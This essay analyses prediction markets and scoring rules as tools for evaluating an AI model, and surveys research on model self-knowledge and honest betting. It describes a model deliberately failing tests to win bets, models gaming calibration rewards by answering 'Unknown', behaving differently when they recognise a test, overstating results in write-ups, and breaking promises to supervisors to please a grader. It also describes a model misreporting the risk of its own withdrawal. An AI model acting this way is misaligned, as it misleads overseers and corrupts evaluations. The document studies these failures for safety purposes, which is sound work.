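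When Bob is certain to trade, the clues have almost no effect. For example, Alice might sell until the price reaches 0.20 and later vote No. Bob then takes the price to 0 and also votes No. With b = 100, Alice makes $47.00 and Bob makes $22.30, which add up to the most the sponsor can lose. Alice stops at 0.20 because at any lower price Bob would earn more by voting Yes and making the average vote 0.50. At exactly 0.20, he earns $22.30 either way. The final price matches the vote but contains almost no information about what they were voting on.

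If Bob might stay out of the market, and would then vote honestly, Alice has to forecast his vote, and her trade can reveal what she knows. But under the LMSR, the price becomes informative only if the chance that Bob stays out is at least 80%, and in one of Chakraborty and Das's examples that chance must be 96%. Real panels have more than two members, so these thresholds won't apply exactly, but they suggest that a sponsor should keep graders out of the market rather than hope that most won't trade.

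### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

Traders on Polymarket seem to have manipulated outcomes for real money. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Until August, a single price reading at the end of the window settled the contract, so a trader with a position could buy or sell Bitcoin in the last few seconds to change the result.

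In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) treated the launch as a natural experiment and studied Bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of a window was about 50% higher than before any such contract existed. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was near even odds, where a small push could decide it. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds. One would expect such a reversal if people were trading to move the price, but not if they were reacting to news.

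They then picked out the 10% of windows with the most unusual late trading. When the late orders went against a side priced at 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in other windows. This difference doesn't prove that the traders meant to change the outcome, because a large late order can flip a contract whatever the motive behind it. They also found 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and roughly broke even in the rest. But they identified these accounts by their profits, so some of the owners may have been lucky.

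The best evidence comes from Polymarket's change to its settlement rule. From 14 August it used the average price over the last 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the final ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. The extra late trading in near-even windows disappeared. Dai and colleagues followed 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspicious windows during the 79 days before the change. Over an equally long period afterwards, those accounts made $8,000. Earlier good luck could explain some of that fall, but it can't explain why the late orders stopped. Polymarket's longer, fifteen-minute contract also seems to have been safer, since late trading around it had risen by only about 7%.

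An AI evaluation is easier to manipulate than the Bitcoin contract. Moving the price of Bitcoin costs money, and in a typical window Binance's trading was thirty times the size of the contract's, whereas M can fail on purpose without spending anything. Averaging prices also worked against the manipulators because they were pushing the price for only a few of the seconds that counted. Averaging M's answers would not give the same protection, because M controls all of them.

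### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast can also change an event without sabotage, because people read it and act on it. This is called performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In the example, a forecast of 10% produces a 10% chance of a run, and the same is true of forecasts of 60% and 90%. Each of these is a fixed point, a forecast that matches the forecaster's belief once it is public.

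Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster expects a better score from the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% than from the honest forecast of 60%, because the outcome is less uncertain. It can do better still by announcing 97%, which makes a bank run about 94% likely. A forecaster that cared only about its score would therefore choose this inaccurate forecast over an honest one that keeps the risk of a run at 10%.

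Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where the highest-scoring report isn't a fixed point, even if only one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, this is almost always so. For yes/no questions, a sponsor can choose a rule that brings the highest-scoring report as close to a fixed point as it likes, but no rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. Such a rule penalizes errors exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, which would be impractical for paying people and might leave an AI system badly trained at the probabilities where penalties are small.

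A market with many small traders does better. None of them can move the price enough to profit from its effect on the world, so the price ends up close to a fixed point. But the market doesn't favour good fixed points over bad ones, so a market on the bank could settle near 90% as easily as near 10%. And in a thin market, or one where many copies of a model act together, a single trader may be large enough to have the newspaper's incentives again.

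### When the price decides whether M is released

A sponsor can avoid some of this by running a decision market, in which it asks for a separate forecast for each possible action and then takes the action with the best forecast. The forecasts then affect the decision in a known way, but traders now have a reason to influence which forecast gets tested.

Suppose a regulator will allow an open release of M only if the market price of a serious incident, given release, is below 5 cents. If M is not released, the market refunds every bet. The price is 4 cents, and a trader has good evidence that the true risk is 10%. With b = 100, raising the price to 10 cents would earn the trader an average of $3.35 if release were certain. But at 10 cents the regulator blocks the release, so the trader gets a refund and no profit. Stopping just below 5 cents earns an average of $1.28, because the release goes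 ahead. The trader therefore does best by withholding most of the bad news, and the regulator approves a model with twice the risk it meant to accept.

A forecaster can also profit by lying about the action not taken. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Applied to M, the example has a regulator compare two release plans and pick the one more likely to give a year without misuse. Plan A has a 50% chance and plan B has a 25% chance. A single forecaster is paid by the logarithmic rule with b = 100. The truthful report is 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports 20% for plan A instead, the regulator picks plan B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the forecaster expects to be $13.10 better off. Nobody learns that the 20% was false, because nobody tries plan A. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike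 can prevent this if there is one forecaster and the sponsor always takes the action that looks best.

One remedy, which Yiling Chen and three co-authors proposed in 2011, is to leave part of the decision to chance. The regulator could allow the release with 95% probability when the price is below 5 cents and 5% probability when it is above, and the market would divide each payoff by the probability of release. An honest trade to 10 cents would then count only one time in twenty but pay twenty times as much. It would again be worth $3.35 on average, so the trader would have no reason to stop at 5 cents.

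This honesty comes with a 5% chance of releasing a model that the regulator thinks is too dangerous. Hudson doubts that people can commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and points out that they may not know the exact probabilities the method requires. A smaller chance of release would make the commitment easier but require larger payoffs. If the chance were one in a thousand, the sponsor would have to multiply the payoffs by a thousand.

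Another approach is to pay for good results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who both recommends an action and predicts its outcome. Hudson objects that paying an expert according to the sponsor's resulting utility requires the sponsor to assign a numerical value to every outcome, which is often difficult.

Hudson's own solution is to make forecasters compete. Each one receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the payments add up to zero. Choosing a more predictable action raises everyone's score equally, so a forecaster gains nothing by steering the regulator towards it. A forecaster that lies about the chosen action loses money to an honest rival. Hudson proved that with at least two forecasters and a suitable decision rule, the regulator picks its preferred action in every equilibrium and gets honest forecasts for that action.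 One such rule judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone has given for it. Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, but no forecaster gains by making them wrong. Randomising can correct some of these forecasts, and with competing forecasters the regulator needs to randomise only among actions it would be willing to take.

The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, but prediction markets are meant to combine information from traders who know different things. The experiments are also small. Neural networks forecast the results of eight possible actions, each with eight possible outcomes, and a simulated decision maker chose among the actions. Without competition, the networks became less accurate overall and steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. Competition prevented both problems and largely removed the habit from networks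 that had already learned it. Copies that share their winnings are another problem, because their payments add up to zero whatever they forecast, so they would lose nothing by agreeing on a lie.

Competition doesn't prevent deliberate failure either. It removes the reward for influencing the regulator's choice, but M can still fail on purpose after the forecasts are submitted. If a rival gives M a 90% chance of success and M reports 5% and then fails, M beats the rival by $225.10, exactly as in the market.

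### Keeping the subject model out

The simplest precaution, and probably the most reliable, is to ban M from trading on itself. Exchanges already apply such bans to people. Kalshi banned and fined several political candidates in April for betting on themselves, according to NPR's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026). The sponsor would lose M's private knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that other models can predict M's behaviour about as well as M can. The ban would be hard to enforce, because it would have to cover copies of M, the developer's staff and anybody who grades the test, and because an AI system can open accounts or pass tips to another trader more easily than a candidate can.

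If the sponsor does want M's own estimate, it could let M take only the side that pays when M succeeds. M would still buy until the price reached 0.90 and earn $36.80 on average, and it would lose money by failing on purpose. But M couldn't correct a price that was too high. For contracts on incidents, M should be allowed to take only the side that pays if nothing goes wrong.

Limits on positions offer only weak protection. With the price at 0.90, a model that could risk only $10 would lower it to 0.81 and collect $61.90 by failing, because bets against a likely event cost little relative to their payout. Limiting the possible winnings would work better than limiting the stake, but if M has nothing else to gain from passing, even a one-dollar prize makes failure the better choice. Limits are more useful against people or companies with a reputation or a product to protect.

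Hiding the price can help prevent the forecast itself from changing the outcome, but it doesn't stop a trader who already holds a position from doing so. If depositors can't see the forecast, it can't start a bank run. A regulator who acts on a secret forecast still changes the outcome, though. Traders in an LMSR also need to see the current price, so the sponsor would have to collect sealed reports instead.

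Using many tasks protects against anyone who controls only a few of them. Suppose a trader holds 1,000 contracts and can spoil one task out of a hundred. If M would otherwise just reach the 60% bar, spoiling that task is worth $1,000 to the trader. If the contract instead pays in proportion to M's score, it is worth $10. M itself can spoil all hundred tasks, so averaging alone doesn't stop it. The sponsor could discourage M from failing on purpose by drawing the tasks that count at random from its ordinary work and not revealing which they are. M would then have to do badly at everything to be sure of winning its bet, and its users would notice.

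## How well do AI systems know their own capabilities?

Banning M from trading on markets about itself means the sponsor loses only the information that M alone has about its abilities. The size of that loss depends on how well models predict their own successes and failures, and on whether they do so better than an outsider with the same information.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose M sees 100 tasks and states its chance of solving each one before attempting any of them.

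| M's stated chance | Number of tasks | Tasks M solves | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| 75% | 50 | 15 | 30% |

M has poor calibration, since its stated probabilities imply 85 successes and it manages 55. But it has fairly good discrimination, because it tends to give higher probabilities to the tasks it goes on to solve. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen task M solved got a higher probability than a randomly chosen task it failed, counting a tie as half. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect ranking scores 1, and M scores 0.75.

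A market can use M's ranking of tasks even though M's probabilities are wrong. If each task has its own contract, which opens at 0.55 with b = 100, M loses an average of $16.03 per contract by moving each price to its stated probability. A trader who has seen M's record knows that M succeeds on 80% of the tasks it rates at 95% and 30% of those it rates at 75%. By moving the prices from 0.55 to 0.80 and 0.30, that trader could earn an average of $13.25 per contract. A model that gave every task a 55% chance would have the right average, but it would earn nothing, and the sponsor would not learn which tasks M can do.

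Poor calibration is therefore easier to repair than poor discrimination, at least while M's overconfidence stays the same from one set of tasks to the next. Poor calibration does more damage in a contract on M's total score. If M's stated probabilities were right and the tasks were independent, M would be almost certain to solve at least 60 of the 100, but its real chance is about 15%. M's ability to rank the tasks doesn't help with that contract.

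### Predictions before and during the work

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on Meta's Llama models and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All are now more than a year old, and their makers have released newer ones.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python tasks from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. The researchers asked each model for its chance of solving each task, warning that it would be very costly to predict success and then fail, and separately had the model attempt the task. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but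 the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. Most Claude models were still worse at making the distinction than several of their rivals.

The researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before stating its chance of success. In a real market, M could privately attempt a practice version of the task and use the result to decide how to bet, so the experiment probably understates what a model could contribute.

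In the second experiment, the models could learn from their mistakes. Each model received nine contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. An accepted contract earned $1 if the model solved the task and lost $1 if it didn't. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, and ran 512 different sequences. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that predicted its own successes perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

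By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially, but mainly by accepting fewer contracts and only slightly by picking better ones. Even at the end, every model's average stated chance of success was above 50%, although each had been failing half the time.

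This experiment can't show whether the models knew anything specific to themselves. For most of the models, the researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A model could do well just by recognising which tasks are hard for AI systems in general.

The third experiment followed ten model set-ups, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, through 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software. A model could take up to 70 actions, such as running a command, and gave a new estimate of its chance of success after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they were learning more about the task, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting gave no better estimates than the others.

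The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early in a task and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. If M behaved like this and could keep trading while it worked, the market price would rise whether or not M was succeeding. The sponsor might do better to use M's estimate from a few steps into the task and ignore later ones.

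Overconfidence would also make it harder for a model to fake a particular score. Suppose the M in the table bets that it will solve exactly 40 of the 100 tasks. It attempts 42 of the tasks it rated at 95%, expecting to solve 40, and deliberately fails all the other tasks. It solves only about 34. Barkan and colleagues think that current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice. But overconfidence doesn't stop M from scoring below a threshold, since it can fail every task.

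Models can also overrate work they have finished. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covered only one research problem, and the models may have learned to write papers that sound successful without believing what they claim. Either way, a sponsor shouldn't settle a contract based on M's own report.

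### Do more capable models know themselves better?

Evidence is mixed on whether self-knowledge improves with general ability. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked 15 models to predict features of their own answers. In one test, each model sorted exam questions by how hard it would find them. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models did no better than the others (68.3% against 68.7%), although they answered more questions correctly.

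That comparison is less informative than it looks. If the model got only one question in a pair wrong, that question counted as harder, but if it got both right, the one with the longer answer did. The reasoning models got 88% of the questions right, so most pairs tested whether they could predict which of their answers would be longer.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour, such as how likely they were to answer correctly or whether an edit to the prompt would change their answer. Each model's skill was its score minus the score of a simple rule based only on how the model usually behaves. For example, if edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, the rule always predicts "no change" and is right 95% of the time.

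The best average skill was +0.147, from DeepSeek-V3.1, a 2025 model, and the rankings on individual tasks didn't follow general ability. A model can reach the maximum of +1 only where the simple rule scores zero. Where the rule scores 0.80, perfect self-knowledge adds only 0.20. The score of +0.147 is therefore closer to the achievable maximum than Zeng and colleagues suggest when they describe all the models as far from +1.

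Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, that larger models usually judge themselves better. But most of the evidence comes from either very small models or large commercial ones, often on different tasks. In one study they cite, which tested only digit manipulation, long reasoning improved a model's answers but made it worse at judging them. They also warn that AUROC partly reflects how good a model is at the task. Adjusting for this can reverse the ranking of models, so a rise in AUROC from one generation to the next may not mean that self-knowledge has improved.

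### Asking for a rating or watching the predictions

The spread of a model's predictions can indicate its ability better than the model's own estimate. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave four models 316 forecasting tasks, such as predicting which patients have diabetes. On 31 of the tasks, they also asked each model how well it expected to do. The three weaker models' answers had little or no relation to their performance. GPT-4o's answers were somewhat useful, but the spread of its predictions was a better guide, accounting for about 60% of the variation in its performance across tasks.

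The explanation is probably that a model can't tell patients apart if it gives them all nearly the same probability. On tasks where GPT-4o-mini's predictions were most spread out, its average AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. A sponsor could check how spread out a model's bets are before any contract pays out, but would need results to check whether the probabilities are too high or too low. Ren and colleagues found that the probabilities for a given task were often all too high or all too low, even when the ranking was good.

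The scale on which a sponsor asks for a probability also affects how informative the answer is. In another study that Liu and colleagues describe, more than 75% of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers. If a sponsor turned such coarse answers directly into trades, two contracts could have the same price even though the model had some basis for telling them apart.

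Models are also poor at predicting what their own forecasts will depend on. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) had models forecast basketball games and public events many times over, then compared the forecasts to find the factual questions on which the forecasts disagreed. Models asked to name those questions in advance matched the real disagreements less well than a random shuffle would have, even though, for the basketball games, they had read every report behind the forecasts. Most of the models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better. But a sponsor choosing variables for a combinatorial market should probably compare many finished forecasts instead of asking a model what matters.

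### Does the subject model know more than its peers?

A model that can predict itself well still has no reason to trade if everyone else can predict it equally well. Researchers call self-knowledge "privileged access" if an outsider can't get it from the same evidence. To test for it, they give a model, M, and another model the same records of M's past behaviour and have both predict what M will do next. If M predicts better, it may have information that isn't in the records.

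Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with those of a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, on nine sets of behaviours. When models saw records of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they went on to do. Claude Sonnet 4 did better, achieving 0.28 from the same records.

An outsider might predict more accurately just because it is better at reading evidence, so the researchers also checked whose behaviour each model's predictions fitted best. They showed the models the exact test questions and asked them to predict their own behaviour. The predictions correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with the predicting model's own (0.27). Newer models in the test, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, showed no clear advantage in self-knowledge over smaller ones.

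Models may have little private knowledge about their ordinary abilities. The same exam subjects tend to be hard for different models, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the measurable variation across subjects is specific to one model. A given model's results had a correlation of 0.83 with the average results of the other models, but only 0.43 with its own predictions, even when it could see the questions.

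Other evidence is more mixed. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict behaviour and found that a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could. But when they paired Qwen with an OpenAI model on one task, each had an advantage in predicting itself. Blandfort and Pawar found that a model's own predictions added a little information to what could be learned from other models' behaviour, although some of that gain may come from understanding the questions well.

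On this evidence, a sponsor gains little by letting M trade if other traders can see M's past results and those of similar models. M's knowledge would be more useful if M had test results that nobody else could see. It might also be more useful if M were hiding an ability, since these experiments measured ordinary tendencies and can't show whether a model knows it is concealing something.

Training might eventually give AI systems better knowledge of their own capabilities. Zeng and colleagues improved self-prediction in three families of open models by rewarding correct answers about their own behaviour, and some of the improvement carried over to new kinds of question. However, when Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, that behaviour changed, so the models' self-descriptions were partly out of date. A sponsor who trained M to forecast itself would have to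 test M again afterwards.

### Knowing how it would behave

A model can know whether it can solve a task without knowing how it would act under pressure or when somebody is trying to mislead it. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to an arithmetic problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the statement wouldn't change their answer.

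Models also tend to underestimate their harmful behaviour. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates that averaged 19 percentage points too low. The gap was 42 points on PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse dangerous tools under pressure. Models therefore seem to overstate what they can do and understate the harm they might cause. These biases would push predictions about the hazardous-skill test in opposite directions, because a pass shows ability but is also a warning sign, and none of these studies shows which bias would be stronger.

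Models also struggle to predict their own refusals. Ezra and colleagues gave models about 1,000 requests, some harmless and others about crime or danger, and asked whether they would answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, worse than guessing. Nearly all the models erred mainly by predicting that they wouldn't answer and then answering. Some of those answers may have been safe, and each model judged whether its own response counted as an answer. Still, a market on how often M answers dangerous requests shouldn't rely on M's own estimate.

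Other models' results are less useful for predicting a model's behaviour than for predicting its exam scores. Models differed most in a test of whether they break the rules while acting as customer service agents, so self-knowledge would have been especially valuable there. But a model's own predictions had a correlation of only 0.11 with its behaviour, and the average behaviour of other models was no help. In simulated workplaces where a model could resort to blackmail or leak documents, watching the model was more useful than asking it. Its behaviour in newly written scenarios had a correlation of 0.56 with its behaviour in the real test, compared with 0.19 for its direct answers. Testing models in new scenarios worked much less well for most of the other behaviours.

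Some of the frontier models almost never misbehaved in the tests of agents, so there was almost no misbehaviour to predict. These models may be safe in those situations, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Very rare behaviour is even harder to predict. If M does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a trader who samples 1,000 of them has a 99% chance of seeing nothing, and M may be no better than the trader at predicting it.

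## Would an AI system bet what it believes?

An AI system may be able to predict accurately what it can do and still have no reason to bet accordingly. The proof that a scoring rule rewards honesty assumes that the trader wants the payoff. For an AI system, the payoff could be points described in a prompt, reward during training, or resources it can use for its own ends.

### Points in a prompt

A model can't exchange points in a prompt for anything, so they affect its choices only if it treats "maximise your points" as an instruction and can work out how to follow it. Betting well for points is therefore evidence that the model follows instructions, but little evidence about whether it would reveal something it had a reason to hide.

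Capable models follow the instruction fairly well. Smolin and Wilder offered models bets that gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if an event happened and lost one point if it didn't. A trader who wants points should take the 2-point bet when it puts the chance above one third, and the 19-point bet when it puts the chance above 5%. Of three models they compared in detail, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to switching at the right probabilities. Weaker models often needed to believe an event was more likely to accept a bet on it than to make an equivalent choice without betting. That may be a form of risk aversion, and probabilities inferred from those bets would be too low.

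Yamin and colleagues told models that their probabilities would be scored by squared error. This changed the answers of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 about as much as repeating the original question did, but it changed Llama 4 Scout's much more. The stronger models may have been giving their best estimates anyway, or they may have ignored the score. The models' medical decisions also contained a little information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities left out. Adding the decision to the probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% for the others. But comparing decisions with probabilities would not expose a model that kept its false reports consistent with its choices.

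Smaller models have a more basic problem with consistency. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six of them for a probability, then presented the same evidence again with a decision and its payoffs. In one case, the penalty was 100 for supporting a student who would have stayed at university and 1,000 for failing to support one who drops out, so the model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above about 9%. The models' probabilities shifted when only the stakes had changed, and their choices could contradict the probabilities they had just stated. Training on correctly worked examples reduced both errors, even in subject areas the training hadn't covered. However, the examples treated the model's own stated probability as correct, so a model that understated a risk when asked would learn to bet as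 if the risk were that low.

### From a forecast to a position

A small trader on an exchange that matches orders hardly moves the price, so it has to decide how much to bet on its forecast instead of trading until the price equals its belief. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, studied this step with Raven-Agent, a program in which a language model estimates probabilities and fixed rules turn them into trades. They calculated what five different rules would have earned from the forecasts the program had made while trading on Polymarket.

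| Rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every contract that looked underpriced | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same contracts, with more money on those that looked most underpriced | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on contracts that looked underpriced by more than 5 cents | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on contracts that also passed checks for risk and poor data | 42 | −4.7% |
| The contracts that passed, with stakes adjusted for the forecast and the risk | 42 | +15.9% |

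The same forecasts produced returns more than 70 percentage points apart under different betting rules. When the model disagreed most with the market, the model was usually wrong, so putting the most money on those contracts lost heavily. The forecasts were poor overall, with an average squared error of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The researchers devised the profitable rule themselves, and it gained $131, partly on contracts that had not yet resolved.

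Because fixed rules chose the stakes, the experiment doesn't measure how far a model's own bets depart from its forecasts. It does show that a position can be a poor guide to a belief without any dishonesty. In March 2026 the model gave an 82% chance that crude oil would not reach $100 by the end of the month, when that side of the contract cost 34.6 cents. The Kelly formula, which sizes bets to make wealth grow fastest in the long run, recommends staking

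(0.82 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 72.5%

of the trader's money. The program proposed a quarter of that, 18.1%, to allow for errors in the forecast. Anyone who saw only the stake and assumed the full formula would infer a belief of 46%.

Letting models choose their own stakes adds another source of error. Wang and colleagues note that the six models in Prediction Arena, which had full control of their trading, frequently ignored the advice about risk in their prompts. Only limits enforced by the software worked, such as a cap of 15% of the account on any one market. Barkan and colleagues tested the simpler choice of whether to accept a contract, and found that models' decisions roughly matched their stated chances of success, although those estimates were overconfident.

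### Gains and losses with real money

All six models in Zhang and colleagues' Prediction Arena lost money, but some AI traders have made large profits. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a startup founder reports that an AI system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the system had already taken most of the easy money and similar systems were competing for the rest. Speed and scale probably explain much of the gain, since a program can bet on hundreds of markets a week while a person may spend hours on one. Skill seems to have helped too, since the company's system came third in a tournament against some of the best human forecasters.

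Other traders' systems have made basic errors. In Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?*, a political scientist describes building an agent that gave Republicans a 52.9% chance of winning both houses of Congress in 2026, on the grounds that the election had already happened and they had won. The political scientist still made 60% on another of the agent's suggestions. Another trader's bot reportedly lost $100,000 by buying a contract for the wrong week.

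Profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue in *Foresight Arena*. They calculate that it takes about 350 resolved predictions to have an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster whose average squared error is 0.02 lower than the market's.

Profit is even weaker evidence of honesty. A sincere trader with bad forecasts loses money, and the winnings in these cases went to the people who ran the models. In Raven-Agent, the model doesn't choose the trades, so its bets are honest only if its stated probabilities are. A sponsor could use a similar program to remove trading errors, but any deliberate bias in the model's stated probabilities would still affect the price.

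### Training with a scoring rule

Reward during training can shape a model whether or not the model wants anything. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 30% of the time, and the model sometimes says 30% and sometimes 60%. The average squared error is 0.21 for answering 30% and 0.30 for answering 60%, so over many questions training favours 30%.

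The method works well on questions with known outcomes. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, worsened models' calibration, and that adding a quadratic score for stated confidence improved it with little loss of accuracy. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues trained an open OpenAI model on 7,076 questions about news events. On 965 new questions, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 11.0 percentage points to 4.3 with the logarithmic rule and 5.7 with the quadratic one. Discrimination improved less, with AUROC rising from 0.72 to 0.74 and 0.75, respectively.

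A language model can change whether its own answer is right, though it can't change the news. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence. When they rewarded the models only with a logarithmic or quadratic score for the stated confidence, one model's accuracy fell to almost zero, even on easy maths questions that it got 95% right after ordinary training. It could earn a perfect score by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. This is the same strategy as M's bet on its own failure, and training produced it.

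A reward for correct answers prevents this if it is large enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and the trainers subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. An honest model with a chance p of being right expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which is never less than the zero it would get by failing on purpose. If the trainers double the penalty, the model expects p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so it does better to give up on hard questions. With the doubled penalty, accuracy on one set of reading questions fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones.

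A well-designed reward can train a model to report accurately without uncovering a belief that the model has a reason to withhold. Suppose M can pass the hazardous-skill test but fails on purpose whenever it recognises the test. M's recorded result is a failure, so the scoring rule rewards it for reporting almost no chance of passing. Or suppose M reports accurately when the trainers will learn the answer and skews its reports when they won't. It earns the same reward as a model that is always honest, so training on that reward doesn't favour the honest model.

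### Learning what the grader wants

A model may also learn to seek approval from its grader, the process that scores its answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

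A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. The grader's influence grew during training on average across 14 coding tests, though not equally on every test. These weren't released models. Safety training might weaken the effect, but it might also just teach a model that graders reward honesty.

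This partly helps a market, because a model that seeks its grader's approval resembles the payoff-seeking trader in the honesty proof and should report accurately if it believes the grader rewards accuracy. But if it has learned that graders prefer reassuring answers about risk, it may understate the risks. A sponsor can't reliably fix this by announcing a scoring rule in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues changed the models' beliefs through training partly because a capable model may interpret a stated preference as a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

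### A stake in the event

Suppose M really does want its winnings. It may still misreport if a dollar is worth more to it in one outcome than in the other. Let a dollar be worth u1 to the trader if the event occurs and u0 if it doesn't. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who believes the probability is p chooses the report r that maximises

p·u1·b log r + (1 − p)·u0·b log(1 − r).

The slope is zero when p·u1/r = (1 − p)·u0/(1 − r), which gives

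r = p·u1 / (p·u1 + (1 − p)·u0).

Suppose a contract pays if M's developer withdraws M within a year, and M puts the chance at 0.30. Money would be worth only a quarter as much to M after withdrawal (u1 = 0.25, u0 = 1), so its best report is 0.075/0.775, or about 0.10. M underreports even though it isn't trying to mislead anyone or affect whether it is withdrawn. The car owner who overpays for insurance has the opposite bias, because money is worth more to the owner after losing the car.

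The sponsor can't distinguish this report from one by a trader who believes 0.10 and has no stake. Hanson cites Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler (1988) for the general point that choices depend on both probabilities and values, so an observer can't infer the probabilities without assuming something about the values. If M had the same stake in many similar contracts, the sponsor could discover the bias by finding that events M priced at 10% happened 30% of the time. The sponsor can't check this with a single contract on M's withdrawal. If the contract is on a catastrophe that would make winnings worthless, M's best report is zero whatever it believes.

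Hanson notes that scoring rules nevertheless work well in practice, for example in weather forecasting. A forecaster's pay is worth about the same whether or not it rains, but the value of an AI system's winnings may depend heavily on whether its developer keeps running it. Whether the system keeps running is closely tied to the questions a sponsor would ask about risk.

Paying traders in lottery tickets deals with risk aversion, but the prize may still be worth more to them in one outcome than in the other. One solution Hanson cites is to make the prizes so extreme that winning is about equally good, and losing about equally bad, whether or not the event occurs. In his own proposal, a lottery insurance game, traders first insure themselves against the event, and the sponsor then pays them in lottery tickets for their reports. In theory, they report what they would believe if they had started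 from a known common prior and updated it on their private information.

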